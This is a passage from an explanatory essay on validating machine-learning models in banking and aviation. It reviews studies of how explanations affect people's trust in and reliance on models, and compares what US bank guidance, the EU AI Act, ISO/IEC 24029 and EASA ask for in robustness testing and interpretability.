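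For high-stakes decisions, Hall, Gill and Schmidt recommend models that people can read directly, such as single decision trees or boosted trees with monotonicity constraints. Such models make errors easier to trace, but they still need debugging. For example, a single tree that split only on the latest repayment status would be easy to read but could make the same errors.

### Trust and warranted trust

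A check can increase people's trust in a model without giving them good reason for it. Jacovi and Miller define trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so a good check should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones.

Researchers can measure part of this by comparing how often people accept correct and incorrect outputs:

discrimination = P(accept | output correct) − P(accept | output wrong)

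Suppose loan officers accept 80 percent of a model's correct outputs and 50 percent of its wrong ones. The 30-point gap measures how well they discriminate between correct and wrong outputs. After the bank adds explanations, they accept 90 percent of the correct outputs and 60 percent of the wrong ones, so they trust the model more but discriminate no better.

The officers may still make better decisions. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, and officers who reject an output always choose the opposite answer, their accuracy rises from 74 to 80 percent only because they follow a good model more often. If the model's accuracy fell to 40 percent, the same explanations would lower the officers' accuracy from 62 to 60 percent. An experiment that uses only a good model can make an explanation look more useful than it is.

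### Experiments on human reliance

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors and other clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw images marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers made some of the models systematically biased, for example by having them diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

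| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the clinicians had images that could have warned them about the bias. These explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant.

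Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with help from a model, and only some could see how it calculated its predictions. Participants who saw a clear model with few variables were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Those who saw a clear model were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. This matters for the experiments on predicting a neuron's activation, because someone can learn to predict a model without learning when it is wrong.

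In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, mainly using mazes, and found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. A list of similar past loans might make a model's recommendation easier for a loan officer to check, but a list of active neurons does not.

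Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

None of these experiments gave people the results of a stability test. The nearest evidence comes from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), in which Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy studied confidence scores. The scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but this alone did not improve their decisions. A stability score might help less, since stable answers can be wrong.

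Specialists can misread such evidence too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular explanation tools. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. So a bank's reviewers may need training before they can judge a diagram of active neurons.

### What official texts ask for

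Official texts on model testing differ in how much they recommend or require either check. US banks long followed SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Regulators replaced it in April 2026. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing requirements for AI in aviation.

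| Text | Perturbation tests | Inspection of internals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Yes, where appropriate | Review of design and mathematics | Replaced |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Not named in the sections on development and validation | "Interpretability measures" are one option | Current, not enforceable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No specific test, but systems must resist errors and attacks | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
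| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Yes, through proofs | No interpretation of neurons required | Voluntary |
| EASA | Yes | Explainability, but no required analysis of neurons | Partly still in development |

### US bank guidance

In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to make small changes to inputs and parameter values and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. They also recommended changing several inputs at once. This would reveal the interaction in the earlier fraud example, where the score rises only for a payment abroad from a new device. The agencies also told banks to test extreme values and to repeat these checks after the model went into use.

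The regulators expected managers to have a plan for bad results, such as changing the model, relying on it less or limiting its use, but they set no tolerance or pass mark. They also wanted reviewers with enough independence and authority to challenge the developers. Satisfactory evidence therefore included both the test results and a record of what the bank did about a weakness.

Reviewers also had to examine the model's theory, assumptions and calculations. Although a trained network's formula describes every calculation, it may not give a readable reason for a score.

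Both kinds of review also needed a comparison with real outcomes. The regulators wanted banks to test forecasts on a period they had not used in development, and said that a sample set aside from the original data was no substitute.

Banks were also supposed to record when staff overrode the model and how those decisions turned out. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. The records can show whether staff reject the outputs that turn out to be wrong, which can help a bank judge whether their trust in the model is warranted.

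The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies is shorter than the old guidance and leaves more decisions to each bank. Its sections on development and validation do not mention sensitivity analysis, but they do mention "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives when reviewing a model's theory is impractical. A bank could present maximum activation analysis as such a measure, although the regulators name no particular technique. Banks can still run perturbation tests, but the new wording gives them less reason to do so.

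The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers ordinary fraud and credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

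### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, guard against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article doesn't specify a perturbation size or require a robustness certificate.

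The law treats models that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts models that detect financial fraud. A bank might therefore have to apply Article 15 to its credit model but not to the fraud model in the earlier examples.

Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and keep test reports in its technical documentation. For credit models, developers assess compliance themselves, though authorities can examine the documents. Other articles require that the system be transparent enough for users to interpret its outputs, and that the people overseeing it know about the tendency to rely too much on those outputs. The experiment with clinicians suggests that explanations alone may do little to prevent such overreliance.

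The dates have moved because the supporting standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the law, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but no such standard yet covers robustness.

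### ISO/IEC 24029

The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report from 2021, sorts ways of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods, such as those used to produce robustness certificates.

The second part covers several properties. Stability is whether a network's decision stays the same across a set of inputs, and sensitivity is how much its output varies. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output, so that people can judge whether those inputs make sense. Reachability is whether a system that acts repeatedly can reach a state such as a collision.

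The natural evidence is a proof and a description of the network and inputs the proof covers. The verifier may use every weight, but nobody has to explain what any neuron represents. The organization must also choose a set of inputs that suits its application, because a proof over a badly chosen set can guarantee a wrong answer, as the stolen card example showed.

The series covers neural networks, so a bank that uses boosted trees can't simply claim to meet it. This gap is odd, since exact verifiers also exist for tree ensembles.

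### Aviation

Aviation engineers traditionally show that their tests have run every part of a program. Like neuron coverage, this is weak evidence that a neural network will work safely, so they need other kinds of evidence.

In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on training data among the evidence it expects. The evidence must show that the system works safely within its declared operating conditions. EASA also wants users and authorities to have enough information to understand the system's purpose, and advises them to consider these kinds of evidence together rather than as separate checklists.

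Under EASA's more specific technical guidance for machine learning that assists or cooperates with people, applicants verify that small input changes produce only small output changes, and separately test the model in adverse conditions. They also examine whether small changes to the training data would produce a very different model, which addresses Hall and Gill's warning about equally accurate models.

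The same guidance allows for cases where engineers can't understand a model's internals well enough. The applicant may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by supervising the model's outputs and switching to a backup. An airline system could therefore be approved without a full explanation of what its neurons do, if the surrounding system kept a wrong output from causing harm.

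These requirements are still changing. EASA has proposed a third issue of its guidance that adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these specifications cover robustness and explainability, and how strict the evidence must be depends on the system's authority and its effect on safety. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.
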